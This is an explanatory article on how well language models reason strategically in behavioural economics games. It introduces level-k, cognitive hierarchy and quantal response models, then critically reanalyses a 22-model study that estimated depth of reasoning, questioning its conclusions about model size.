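# How well language models reason strategically in behavioural economics games: model size, depth of reasoning and demographic cues

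## The games, and the models of limited reasoning used to score players

Behavioural game theory is a branch of economics that studies how people choose when the outcome also depends on what others choose. In its experiments, subjects, mostly students, play games with short rules for cash prizes, and researchers infer from the choices how far each subject has thought about the others. In the last few years, researchers have tested large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on the same games. They want to know whether larger models play better, where models fail to anticipate other players, and how much the wording of a game or a description of the player changes the choice. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give practical reasons for this interest. Software agents that trade, negotiate and manage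 supplies must anticipate what other parties will do, and people take strategic advice from chatbots.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* defines a game as a set of players, a finite list of strategies for each, and a payment to each player for every combination of strategies. With two players, the payments fit into a grid called the payoff matrix. The matrix below shows a Prisoner's Dilemma from a 1993 experiment by Andreoni and Miller, which *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) uses as a worked example. The first number in each cell goes to the row player, the second to the column player.

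| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 7, 7 | 0, 12 |
| **Row defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff, given what they believe the others will do. If the row player expects the column player to cooperate, defecting is the best response because it gives 12, while cooperating gives 7. If the row player expects a defection, defecting is still the best response because it gives 4, while cooperating gives 0. Defecting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a best response to everything the other side could do.

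A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who defects alone raises their payoff from 7 to 12. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperating alone drops from 4 to 0. Each player therefore gets 4 in equilibrium, although both would get 7 if they cooperated.

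Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get credit for the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. People sometimes cooperate in the game. Goeree and colleagues report cooperation rates of 10–20% for most rounds of Andreoni and Miller's experiment when subjects kept meeting new partners, and 20–25% in a similar experiment with slightly different payoffs.

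The Prisoner's Dilemma is a weak test of reasoning about others. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does, so a player needs to know only their own payoffs and can ignore the other's thinking. A defection therefore shows only that the subject can compare two pairs of payoffs. Cooperation is harder to interpret, since it could come from kindness or from misreading the payoff table.

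### Four other standard games

In the stag hunt, each player chooses either a safe action or a risky one that is rewarded only if everyone chooses it. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) analyses a version in which the risky action earns 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action earns a fixed amount between 0 and 1. Everyone playing safe and everyone taking the risk are both equilibria, so a player who knows this still has to guess which one the others have in mind.

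In a public goods game, each member of a group puts money into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally, whatever each member gave. In the version that Milinski (2026) describes in *Economic Games*, the experimenter doubles the fund. In a group of four, each member then gets back 50 cents for every dollar they give, so giving nothing is the dominant strategy, although the group earns most when everyone gives everything. Human groups usually start with some cooperation, which collapses after several rounds.

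The beauty contest, or guessing game, asks each player for a number from 0 to 100 and gives the prize to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces other readers will find prettiest. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, because if everyone named the same higher number, any one player could win outright by choosing a lower one.

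*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to prompt step-by-step reasoning and little else. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. No pair of fixed requests is an equilibrium, because at least one player could always gain by changing their request. The equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each player picks a request at random according to set probabilities.

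### Two-thirds of the average, worked through

Getting to 0 in the beauty contest requires reasoning about the other players. Two-thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so higher guesses are pointless. If everyone sees this, the target cannot exceed 44.4; if everyone sees that as well, it cannot exceed 29.6, and so on. Each further step adds an assumption about what the other players have worked out, and reaching 0 takes an unlimited number of these steps.

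Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the two-thirds version with 67 students in four sessions, for a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13), and proposed a more modest account of what they were doing. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson worked out a similar scheme for other games at about the same time, and economists now call it the level-k model. A level-0 player does not reason about others and names a number at random, which comes to 50 on average. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0 with two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player best-responds to level 1 with 22.2. In general a level-k player names 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, so the next guesses are 14.8 and 9.9, and the series approaches 0 without reaching it. (Strictly, the best guess is a shade lower, because a player's own number enters the average. In groups of fifteen or more the difference is small, and Nagel found no sign that subjects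 tried to compute it.)

A level-3 player in this scheme is certain that everybody else is at level 2, which is an odd thing to be certain of, and the deeper the player, the further such a belief strays from the real mix of people. Camerer and colleagues replaced it. In their cognitive hierarchy each player believes that the others are a mixture of all lower steps, in proportions taken from a Poisson distribution:

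$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!}$$

Here f(k) is the share of players who do k steps of reasoning, and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The distribution is Poisson because each further step puts more load on working memory, so the ratio of step-k players to step-(k−1) players should shrink as k grows. In a Poisson distribution, that ratio is τ/k. A step-k player knows the relative numbers of players who do fewer steps but overlooks the possibility that others do k or more.

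With τ = 1.5, the formula puts 22% of players at step 0 and 33% at step 1. A step-2 player considers only those two groups and rescales their shares to 40% and 60%, an example Kader and Lee also give. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the step-2 guess is two-thirds of that, 26.7. A step-3 player adds the step-2 group to the mixture, with weights of 28%, 41% and 31%, and guesses 23.9. At higher steps the guess changes little because so few players remain to add, and it settles near 22.3.

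| Steps of reasoning | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) | Distance of the level-k guess from 24.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 14.6 |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

The last column compares each guess with those of real people. First-round guesses in Nagel's two-thirds sessions averaged 36.73, which puts the winning number at about 24.5. A level-2 guess would have come very close, but a level-3 guess would have been no closer than a level-1 guess. The equilibrium guess of 0, which none of the 67 students chose, would have been barely closer than 50 and would have lost to any rival guess from 1 to 48.

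A player can therefore show any one of equilibrium play, deep reasoning and good play against real opponents without the other two. Which of these an experiment rewards depends on the opponents. If all the other players name 0, naming 0 is correct. In their repeated beauty contest, Kader and Lee grouped each language model with ten copies of itself, so low guesses that would have lost in Nagel's classroom can win.

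### What a guess can and cannot reveal

The level-k account fits human guesses reasonably well. Nagel ran sessions with targets of one-half and two-thirds of the average. With each target, nearly half of the first-round guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 number, and no more than about a tenth were at level 3 or deeper. A starting point of 50 fit the guesses better than one of 100, which is evidence against the idea that subjects eliminated impossible numbers from the top down, as the textbook derivation of 0 does.

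But a guess shows only how many steps of reasoning a player took, and the player may have been able to take more. A player who sees the whole argument for 0, but expects the others not to see it, should guess something near 25. The number of steps credited to a guess also depends on the scoring model. A guess of 22.3 counts as about two steps in the level-k column above, but as a very large number in the column next to it.

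When Nagel's subjects played four rounds, with the results written on the blackboard after each, their guesses fell steeply, but most of them were starting from a lower number rather than reasoning more deeply. In one two-thirds session, the median guess went from 35 to 17, then 9, then 3. Nagel recomputed the steps of reasoning, starting each round from the previous round's average instead of from 50, and found that the most common choice stayed at about two steps throughout.

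Group size also matters. With only two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 is a dominant strategy and a player can choose it without predicting what the opponent will do. Camerer and colleagues point out that every player who does at least one step of reasoning should then choose 0. Real subjects choose 0 more often in pairs than in threes, but far less often than the model predicts.

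"A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games" fits τ to 24 sets of beauty contest data and reports a median of 1.61. Across nearly a hundred varied games, most estimates fell between 1 and 2, and the paper suggests 1.5 as a default for a new game. Estimates differed widely between groups of people, with 1.0 for company chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for students at the California Institute of Technology and 3.7 for game theorists. When the multiplier was above 1, so that the equilibrium lay at the top of the range, τ dropped to 0.1 or less. Because τ varies so much, a claim that a language model reasons "at human level" needs to specify which people it is compared with and in which game.

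The 11–20 game removes some of the ambiguity. Its natural starting point is 20, the largest sum available without any thought, and each step of reasoning lowers the request by one, so 19 is level 1, 18 is level 2 and 17 is level 3. The equilibrium probabilities are those that make a player indifferent between the requests used in equilibrium. Asking for 20 earns 20 for sure. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus a chance of the bonus, which averages 20 in total only if the opponent asks for 20 with probability 5%. By the same calculation, 18 requires the opponent to ask for 19 with probability 10%, and so on down. Arad and Rubinstein gave the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory. The bottom row below shows what each request would have earned on average against them.

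| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Average earnings (shekels) | at most 14.2 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

Almost three-quarters of the students stopped at one to three steps of reasoning. The best request against the students was 17, which corresponds to level 3. A player who played the equilibrium mixed strategy against them would have averaged 20.3 shekels, barely more than the 20 shekels guaranteed by requesting 20.

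Arad and Rubinstein also asked the students afterwards to explain their choices. Nearly all who had requested 17, 18 or 19 described reasoning in steps. Requests from 11 to 16 would count as levels 4 to 9 on paper, but their owners frequently described them as guesses, and only one student in the whole group reported a fourth step. A low request can come from a very deep reasoner or from someone who picked a number, and the number alone does not separate them. (A game can measure depth only as far as different depths lead to different actions.)

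### Choices with errors

Above level 0, the players in both models never slip: they always take the best response to their beliefs. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, took the opposite route. They kept the equilibrium assumption that players have accurate expectations of one another, and dropped the assumption that players always choose the better action. In a quantal response, better-paying actions are more likely but not certain. With two actions that have expected payoffs π₁ and π₂, the usual (logit) form is

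$$\Pr(1) = \frac{e^{\lambda \pi_1}}{e^{\lambda \pi_1} + e^{\lambda \pi_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda(\pi_1 - \pi_2)}}$$

where λ (lambda) is the precision, the strength with which payoffs govern choices. Consider a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma above who is sure that the other will defect, so that cooperating pays 0 and defecting pays 4.

| Precision λ | Chance of cooperating (pays 0) | Chance of defecting (pays 4) |
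|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 99.97% |

When λ is zero the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the quantal response approaches a best response. Choice probabilities depend only on the differences between payoffs, so larger mistakes are rarer. If an experimenter multiplies every payoff by ten, λ has to be ten times smaller to describe the same behaviour, so estimates of λ from games with different stakes are not directly comparable.

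In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the other's actual choice probabilities. For this Prisoner's Dilemma with λ = 0.4, both players cooperate about 16% of the time, within the range Andreoni and Miller observed. As the players' errors shrink to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium explains too much, because it can accommodate any pattern of behaviour in any game of this kind. Goeree and colleagues answer that this holds only if the errors attached to different actions may follow different distributions or depend on each other. Nearly everyone assumes in practice that the errors are independent and come from one distribution, in which case a player must choose the better of two actions at least half the time. The answer seems right, but the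 restriction is loose in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where, as Goeree and colleagues concede, the model can produce any cooperation rate below 50%. The restriction is still useful, because it implies that a player who cooperates in most rounds of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma cannot be a payoff-maximiser who makes errors, at any level of precision. Such a player must care about something other than the payoffs in the table or have misunderstood them.

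A single model can also combine limited depth with noisy choice. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer call theirs truncated quantal response equilibrium (TQRE) in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*. Researchers who fit TQRE to language models estimate a depth, τ, and a precision, usually written γ (gamma).

### A language model as a subject

To use a language model as a subject, an experimenter writes the rules of the game into a prompt and reads the model's choice from its reply. Kader and Lee first asked each model questions about the rules and winning conditions, 25 times each, to check that it could answer them. They then posed the standard beauty contest 100 times in separate conversations, so that no answer could influence the next, and treated the replies like those of 100 people in a laboratory.

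The analogy between a group of people and repeated replies from one model is useful but loose. A hundred students differ in schooling, patience and interest in money. A hundred replies from one model differ because the software picks each next word at random, using probabilities the model assigns. A τ of 1.5 therefore describes a population of different thinkers when the players are people, but the spread of a single system's answers when the player is a model.

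Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model draws each word. Near 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. The calculation uses the logit formula, with the model's internal scores for words in place of payoffs and temperature in place of 1/λ. Unlike 1/λ, temperature acts on words and has no connection to the payoffs of actions, so a model that has misread the game will give the same bad answer over and over at low temperature. Kader and Lee used a temperature of 0.5, repeated the work at 0.25 and 0.75, and found little effect on the depth of reasoning.

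Model size usually means the number of parameters, the values a model adjusts during training. Developers of openly downloadable models publish this number, often in the model's name. For example, Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which have 31 and 27 billion parameters, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Companies that sell access to closed models mostly don't publish the number, so a clean comparison of sizes generally requires open models.

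Models differ in training as well as size. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to work through a problem at length before answering. Kader and Lee compared three such models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, with three standard models of the GPT-4 generation. The two types have since become less distinct. As they note, developers may train newer standard models on the output of reasoning models, and some of the skill probably carries over.

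A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, resembles the written explanations that Arad and Rubinstein collected, and researchers use it in a similar way. Zhang and Sarkar had a separate model extract from each chain of thought what the player expected its opponent to do, then checked whether the submitted action was a best response to that expectation. They claim only that the two are consistent. This caution is justified, because earlier studies found that models often act on features of a prompt that their explanations leave out. Zhang and Sarkar also raise a problem that human experiments hardly have. The training text presumably includes decades of published results on these games, so a model may answer 0 or 22 because the number appeared in that text.

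Experimenters can also use a persona prompt, which tells the model to act as a person with stated characteristics, such as a 70-year-old retired teacher living in a small town. The rules and payoffs stay the same, so with enough samples under each description, experimenters can attribute a difference in choices to the description.

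## Estimating depth of reasoning from matrix games: the 22-model study

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 language models on 13 small games. For every model in every game, they used truncated quantal response equilibrium (TQRE) to estimate τ, the average depth of reasoning. The paper, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, concludes that a few reasoning models lead the rest and that size alone does not determine depth. Its appendix supports the first conclusion in a weaker form but undermines most of the evidence on size, because many of the estimates carry no information about depth.

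### Thirteen games, thirty choices each

Sixteen of the 22 models were ordinary releases from 2024 and January 2025. They ranged from IBM's Granite-3.1-3B-MoE, with 3 billion parameters, to Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion, and included closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Five of the sixteen were reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The other six of the 22 were distilled models that DeepSeek made by training smaller open models on R1's output.

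Nine of the games are versions of a competitive game with three actions per player, the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of these three has a baseline version and two with altered payoffs. In a sequential game, one player moves first and the other responds. In two "Bayesian" games, the player sees two possible payoff matrices and the probability of each. In a signalling game, the second player sees a false matrix and knows it is false.

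Jia and colleagues collected 30 independent replies per model and game. Each prompt contained a matrix and no story. They told the model to maximise the number it would get, and to reply with a row or column number and no thinking process. A standard model therefore had to answer at once, while a reasoning model could still work through the problem in its hidden chain of thought. This difference accounts for part of any gap between the two types.

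### From choices to a depth

The baseline stag hunt is a convenient example of how TQRE converts a set of choices into a depth of reasoning. If both players take the risky action, each gets 8. A player who takes the risk alone gets 0. The safe action earns 7 if the other player takes the risk and 5 if not.

1. As in a cognitive hierarchy, each choice comes from a player whose level k is a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean τ. The example uses τ = 1.5.

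2. Beliefs also follow the cognitive hierarchy, so a level-k player gives each lower level h the weight

$$W_h^{(k)} = \frac{f(h)}{f(0) + \dots + f(k-1)}$$

A level-1 player assumes its opponent chooses at random, so its expected payoff is 4 from the risky action and 6 from the safe one. A level-2 player assumes a 40% chance that its opponent is level 0 and a 60% chance that it is level 1.

3. Given those beliefs, each action a has an expected payoff U, and the player chooses by a quantal response with precision γk:

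$$p^{(k)}(a) = \frac{e^{\gamma k\,U^{(k)}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\gamma k\,U^{(k)}(b)}}$$

Level 0 has a precision of zero, so it picks at random. Players at higher levels are both better informed and more precise. With γ = 1, level 1 plays safe 88% of the time. Level 2 therefore expects its opponent to take the risk only 27% of the time, which makes the expected payoff of the safe action 3.4 points higher. Because level 2 also has twice the precision of level 1, it plays safe 99.9% of the time.

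4. The predicted frequency of each action is the average over levels, weighted by the Poisson shares. In the example it comes to 85% safe choices.

5. A computer searches for the τ and γ that make the observed choices most probable. If c(a) is the number of times the model chose action a, it maximises the log-likelihood

$$\sum_a c(a)\,\ln p(a;\,\tau,\gamma)$$

summed over both players' roles. A value near zero means the fitted model predicted nearly every choice. In a game with two actions per player, random prediction gives −1.386 per pair of choices (minus the logarithm of 4), and with three actions per player it gives −2.197.

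### The estimates

The table gives τ for six of the models.

| Game | o1-preview | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Llama 405B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, baseline | 4.74 | 1.31 | 0.08 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.30 |
| Competitive, high stakes | 4.31 | 2.09 | 1.20 | 1.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Competitive, low stakes | 3.13 | 2.43 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.55 |
| Stag hunt, baseline | 2.80 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 1.07 |
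| Stag hunt, high payoff | 0.63 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stag hunt, asymmetric | 1.32 | 3.94 | 3.94 | 1.51 | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, baseline | 0.14 | 3.35 | 2.72 | 1.67 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, high punishment | 0.07 | 3.94 | 1.32 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, low punishment | 1.48 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 1.50 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Sequential | 2.85 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
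| Bayesian, 50% | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 1.97 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Bayesian, 90% | 4.23 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 1.95 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Signalling | 3.98 | 3.08 | 3.08 | 3.59 | 1.54 | 2.34 |

Among the sixteen main models, o3-mini had the highest τ in seven of the thirteen games, o1 in six and R1 in five, counting ties. R1 tied with o3-mini in all five. QwQ-32B came first in the low-stakes competitive game and the 3-billion-parameter Granite in the baseline Prisoner's Dilemma.

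The case against size as an explanation rests on results like Granite's and on the two Llama models, which are from the same family but differ about fiftyfold in size. The 405-billion-parameter version scored below the 8-billion version in 8 of the 13 games. Jia and colleagues add that R1 is a top model "despite not being the largest". Whether it is the largest depends on whether one counts all 671 billion of its parameters, which is more than the larger Llama has, or only the roughly 37 billion it uses for each word.

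To compare the models with people, the study used a three-action game from Stahl and Wilson's 1994 experiments. In this game, different depths of reasoning do lead to different actions. The bottom row has the highest average payoff against a random opponent, at 48. The middle row is best against an opponent who has worked that out, yielding 43 compared with 28 and 11 for the other rows. The top row is the equilibrium choice. Six models scored above the human subjects. An earlier preprint of the study, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, reported 17, but also counted models with chain-of-thought prompts. One game is weak evidence for either figure, and Jia and colleagues warn against treating a higher τ as better.

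### Reasoning styles, length and chain-of-thought prompts

To explain why the leaders do well in different games, Jia and colleagues read the available reasoning texts of o1, o3-mini and R1 in the three baseline games. Some were the companies' summaries rather than the full reasoning chains. The coders used a fixed rubric and did not know which model had written each text.

Jia and colleagues found that o1 nearly always used maximin, a worst-case rule that selects the action whose lowest possible payoff is highest. In the stag hunt, for example, it preferred the row that guaranteed 5 to the row that might yield 8. At times it assumed that the opponent wanted to hurt it. o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and responded to it, falling back on maximin when it was unsure. R1 also began from the opponent's likely move, but assumed that the opponent would pursue their own payoff and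 not do harm for its own sake. They think this assumption helps R1 in cooperative games and hurts it in competitive ones.

Maximin is an odd style for the model with the highest τ in the study, because τ is supposed to count steps of reasoning about the opponent and a maximin player looks only at their own payoffs.

Models that reasoned at greater length did not consistently have a higher τ. The table shows the mean number of tokens (words or pieces of words) each model generated per answer.

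| | o1-preview | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 7,747 | 8,938 | 10,980 |
| Stag hunt | 3,198 | 5,967 | 1,765 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3,473 | 5,944 | 2,318 |

Jia and colleagues note that o1 wrote the least of the three models in competitive games, where it scored highest, and that R1 wrote the least in the stag hunt. They interpret long reasoning chains as a sign of hesitation, and describe R1 returning repeatedly to the same doubts in the competitive game. But the comparison involves only three models, and the pattern reverses within o1, which wrote more than twice as much in the competitive game as in either of the other games. A better test would compare long and short answers from the same model to the same game.

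Jia and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting by replacing the ban on visible thinking with a request to reason step by step. In the baseline competitive game, Claude 3 Opus rose from 1.13 to 4.26, while GPT-4o fell from 1.54 to 0.51. They attribute Claude's rise to starting from a suitable rule, maximin, and catching its own arithmetic mistakes. They attribute GPT-4o's fall to wrongly assuming that its opponent was trying to minimise its payoff, then building on that error. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because o1 sometimes made the same assumption and still came first.

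Across the thirteen models that received the new prompt, τ rose in 81 of the 166 comparisons between the two sets of estimates and fell in 85. According to the preprint, the prompt helps when τ starts low and does little otherwise. Noise alone would produce the same pattern, because unusually low estimates tend to be higher the second time and unusually high ones lower.

### Fits in which any depth does equally well

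TQRE has two parameters, and in the stag hunt the data consist of little more than one number, the share of safe choices. Very different depths can predict the same share:

| Precision γ | Depth τ | Predicted share of safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 1.2 | 85% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 85% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 85% |

No amount of data from this game could distinguish these three players, even though one might reason shallowly and make few errors while another reasons deeply and makes many. A larger game or a joint fit across several games would help, but Jia and colleagues fitted each game separately.

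When γ = 0, τ cannot be estimated at all. The precision γk is zero at every level, so every level picks at random and the predicted frequencies are equal whatever the value of τ. The likelihood is therefore flat in τ, and the estimate is just the value at which the fitting software stopped.

This is common in the study. The appendix lists γ for the sixteen main models in thirteen games, and 79 of the 208 values are 0.000. For GLM-4 and DeepSeek-V2.5, γ is zero in every game but one. Where it is zero, their likelihoods are exactly at chance, yet their τ estimates range from about 0.2 to 1.5, which looks like ordinary variation between contexts.

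The same problem affects the top-ranked models. Five models tie for first place in the 90% Bayesian game, each with τ = 4.225. For three of them (o1, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini), γ is zero and the likelihood is at chance level.

A model can get a chance-level fit without choosing at random. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, no combination of τ and γ predicts cooperation more than half the time, so the best TQRE fit for a model that cooperates in all 30 trials is γ = 0, which predicts 50%. A model that chose at random would get the same fit. The baseline stag hunt has the same defect. The safe action is best at every level from 1 up, so a model that always takes the risk also ends up at γ = 0, even though it would reach the best outcome for both sides against a copy of itself. Nine of the sixteen models have γ = 0 in that game.

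For the comparison of the two Llama models, the consequences are severe. These are the eight games in which the small one scored higher.

| Game | 405B: τ | 405B: γ | 8B: τ | 8B: γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, baseline | 0.988 | 1.461 | 1.298 | 0.000 |
| Competitive, high stakes | 0.910 | 0.589 | 0.964 | 0.000 |
| Competitive, low stakes | 0.177 | 16.412 | 1.548 | 0.000 |
| Stag hunt, baseline | 0.379 | 0.000 | 1.066 | 1.009 |
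| Stag hunt, high payoff | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.717 | 0.000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, baseline | 1.368 | 0.025 | 1.431 | 0.337 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, low punishment | 1.180 | 0.000 | 1.475 | 0.081 |
| Signalling | 1.543 | 37.102 | 2.336 | 48.384 |

In six of the eight games, at least one of the two τ values is arbitrary. In the baseline Prisoner's Dilemma, neither γ is zero, but both likelihoods are within 0.02 of chance and the τ values differ by only 0.06. The remaining game is the signalling game, but its columns in the appendix's tables of γ and likelihood appear to be swapped with those for the sequential game, because the likelihoods under "Signaling" include the chance values for three actions and the signalling game has only two. If so, the true γ for both Llamas in the signalling game is also zero.

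The likelihoods in the competitive games, if anything, suggest the opposite. The 8-billion-parameter model's likelihood is exactly at chance in all three, meaning that payoffs explain none of its choices. The 405-billion-parameter model's is better than chance in each, by a wide margin in two, so payoffs explain some of its choices.

Jia and colleagues present γ mainly as a control, so that careless choices do not count as shallow reasoning. This works only when γ is above zero and the game can separate its effect from that of τ. Their regressions on demographic personas have the same problem, because they use τ as the outcome.

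### Depths the matrices cannot separate

When γ is large and the fit is good, what τ measures depends on whether players at different levels of reasoning choose different actions. Readers can work this out from the payoff matrices in the appendix.

| Game | Best action at level 1 | Best action at level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, baseline | safe | safe |
| Stag hunt, high payoff | risky | risky |
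| Stag hunt, asymmetric | row player indifferent, column player safe | safe |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, baseline and low punishment | defect | defect |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, high punishment | row player indifferent, column player defects | row player cooperates, column player defects |
| Sequential (first mover) | middle row | middle row |
| Bayesian (both) and signalling | first row or column | first row or column |
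| Competitive (all three) | top row, right column | changes with the level |

In eight of the thirteen games, players at every reasoning level from 1 up make the same choice. In each of the Bayesian and signalling games, which were meant to test reasoning under uncertainty, the first row gives the row player a higher payoff in both matrices whatever the column player does, and the first column gives the column player a higher payoff whatever the row player does. A player can therefore choose the best action without knowing which matrix is real or what the opponent will do.

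*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) classifies all 144 two-by-two games with strictly ranked payoffs. In the 36 games where both players have a dominant action, play reaches the equilibrium at level 1, so a second step of reasoning does not change the outcome.

In such a game, τ is a measure of consistency. With large γ, only level-0 players ever cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they do so half the time, so the predicted rate of defection is

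$$\Pr(\text{defect}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-\tau}$$

Solving for τ gives the depth that TQRE assigns to each possible result in 30 trials:

| Cooperative choices out of 30 | Best-fitting τ |
|---|---|
| 0 | no upper limit |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 |
| 15 or more | 0 |

If a model always defects, τ has no finite best estimate, so the reported value depends on where the software stops. One cooperative reply out of thirty lowers the estimate to 2.7, and two lower it to 2.0. A single reply therefore separates "three steps" of reasoning from "two steps", although in both cases the model only had to compare its own payoffs.

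The competitive games are the only ones where the levels really diverge, but they have a different problem. Jia and colleagues describe them as games in which one player's gain balances the other's loss, but the matrices they print don't fit that description. In the baseline version, the two payoffs add up to 0, 3 or 5, depending on the cell. Their argument that maximin is the right approach relies on the description, because assuming a hostile opponent makes sense when the opponent can gain only at one's expense.

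Best responses in these games also cycle as the level of reasoning rises. In the baseline game, with sharp choices and τ at 4.26 (the value for Claude 3 Opus with the chain-of-thought prompt), the row player's best action is the top row at level 1, the middle row at levels 2 and 3, and the top row again at level 4. In the reasoning that Jia and colleagues quote, Claude chose the top row because its worst outcome was no worse than the others' and its best outcome was 10. This reasoning compares Claude's own payoffs and shows nothing like a fourth step of reasoning about the opponent, but the fit cannot distinguish the two because both lead to the top row.

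The matrix for the high-punishment Prisoner's Dilemma may contain a misprint. It gives the row player −5 for mutual defection but the column player 5. Defection is then not dominant for the row player, who gets 0 instead of −5 by cooperating against a defector. In the only equilibrium, the row player cooperates and the column player defects. If the column player's payoff should also be −5, the game becomes Chicken, in which each player wants to give way only if the other does not. Both actions would then average 5 against a random opponent, so players at every level would be indifferent and the game could not be used to estimate τ or γ.

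It would help to use a game in which each level of reasoning has its own best action, such as the 11–20 game and others that Zhang and Sarkar use against opponents at ten different levels.

### What remains of the conclusions about size

The published version has the same τ table as the preprint. Its main correction to the ranking is to count o1 first in six games rather than four, and the table supports six. The mismatches between τ and the rest of the appendix remain.

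The rows for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 appear to be swapped between tables. In the τ table, R1 has nearly the same values as o3-mini in game after game. In the tables of γ and likelihood, the row labelled V3 matches o3-mini, while the row labelled R1 resembles the row for Google's Gemma, whose τ values are close to V3's. If the labels are correct, R1's first place in the baseline stag hunt is based on γ = 0. If they are swapped back, R1's results look like those of the other strong reasoning models.

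Other discrepancies are harder to fix. o1's τ for the baseline Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.143. At that value, the formula above allows at most 57% defection and a log-likelihood no better than about −1.14, but the table gives −0.023, which requires near-certain defection. The likelihood is more believable than the τ, because o1's worst-case rule leads to defection, which has a lowest payoff of 1, compared with 0 for cooperation. If the likelihood is right, o1's very low τ is an error, and part of the argument that caution holds o1 back in mixed-motive games is also wrong.

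Granite's first place in the same game is just as doubtful. Its τ is 3.90 and its likelihood is −0.454, which corresponds to cooperating in about 6% of its choices. More consistent defection must produce a higher τ in this game, but four models with a likelihood of −0.023 defected more consistently than Granite and have a lower τ.

With R1 in its proper row, those four models are o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and R1, all reasoning models. None of the eleven standard models comes close to their consistency, and among the reasoning models only QwQ-32B falls short. The study's most robust result is that models which worked through the problem before answering nearly always found a dominant action, while models that had to answer at once often did not. This difference reflects training and working time. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so size does not explain the gap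 between them.

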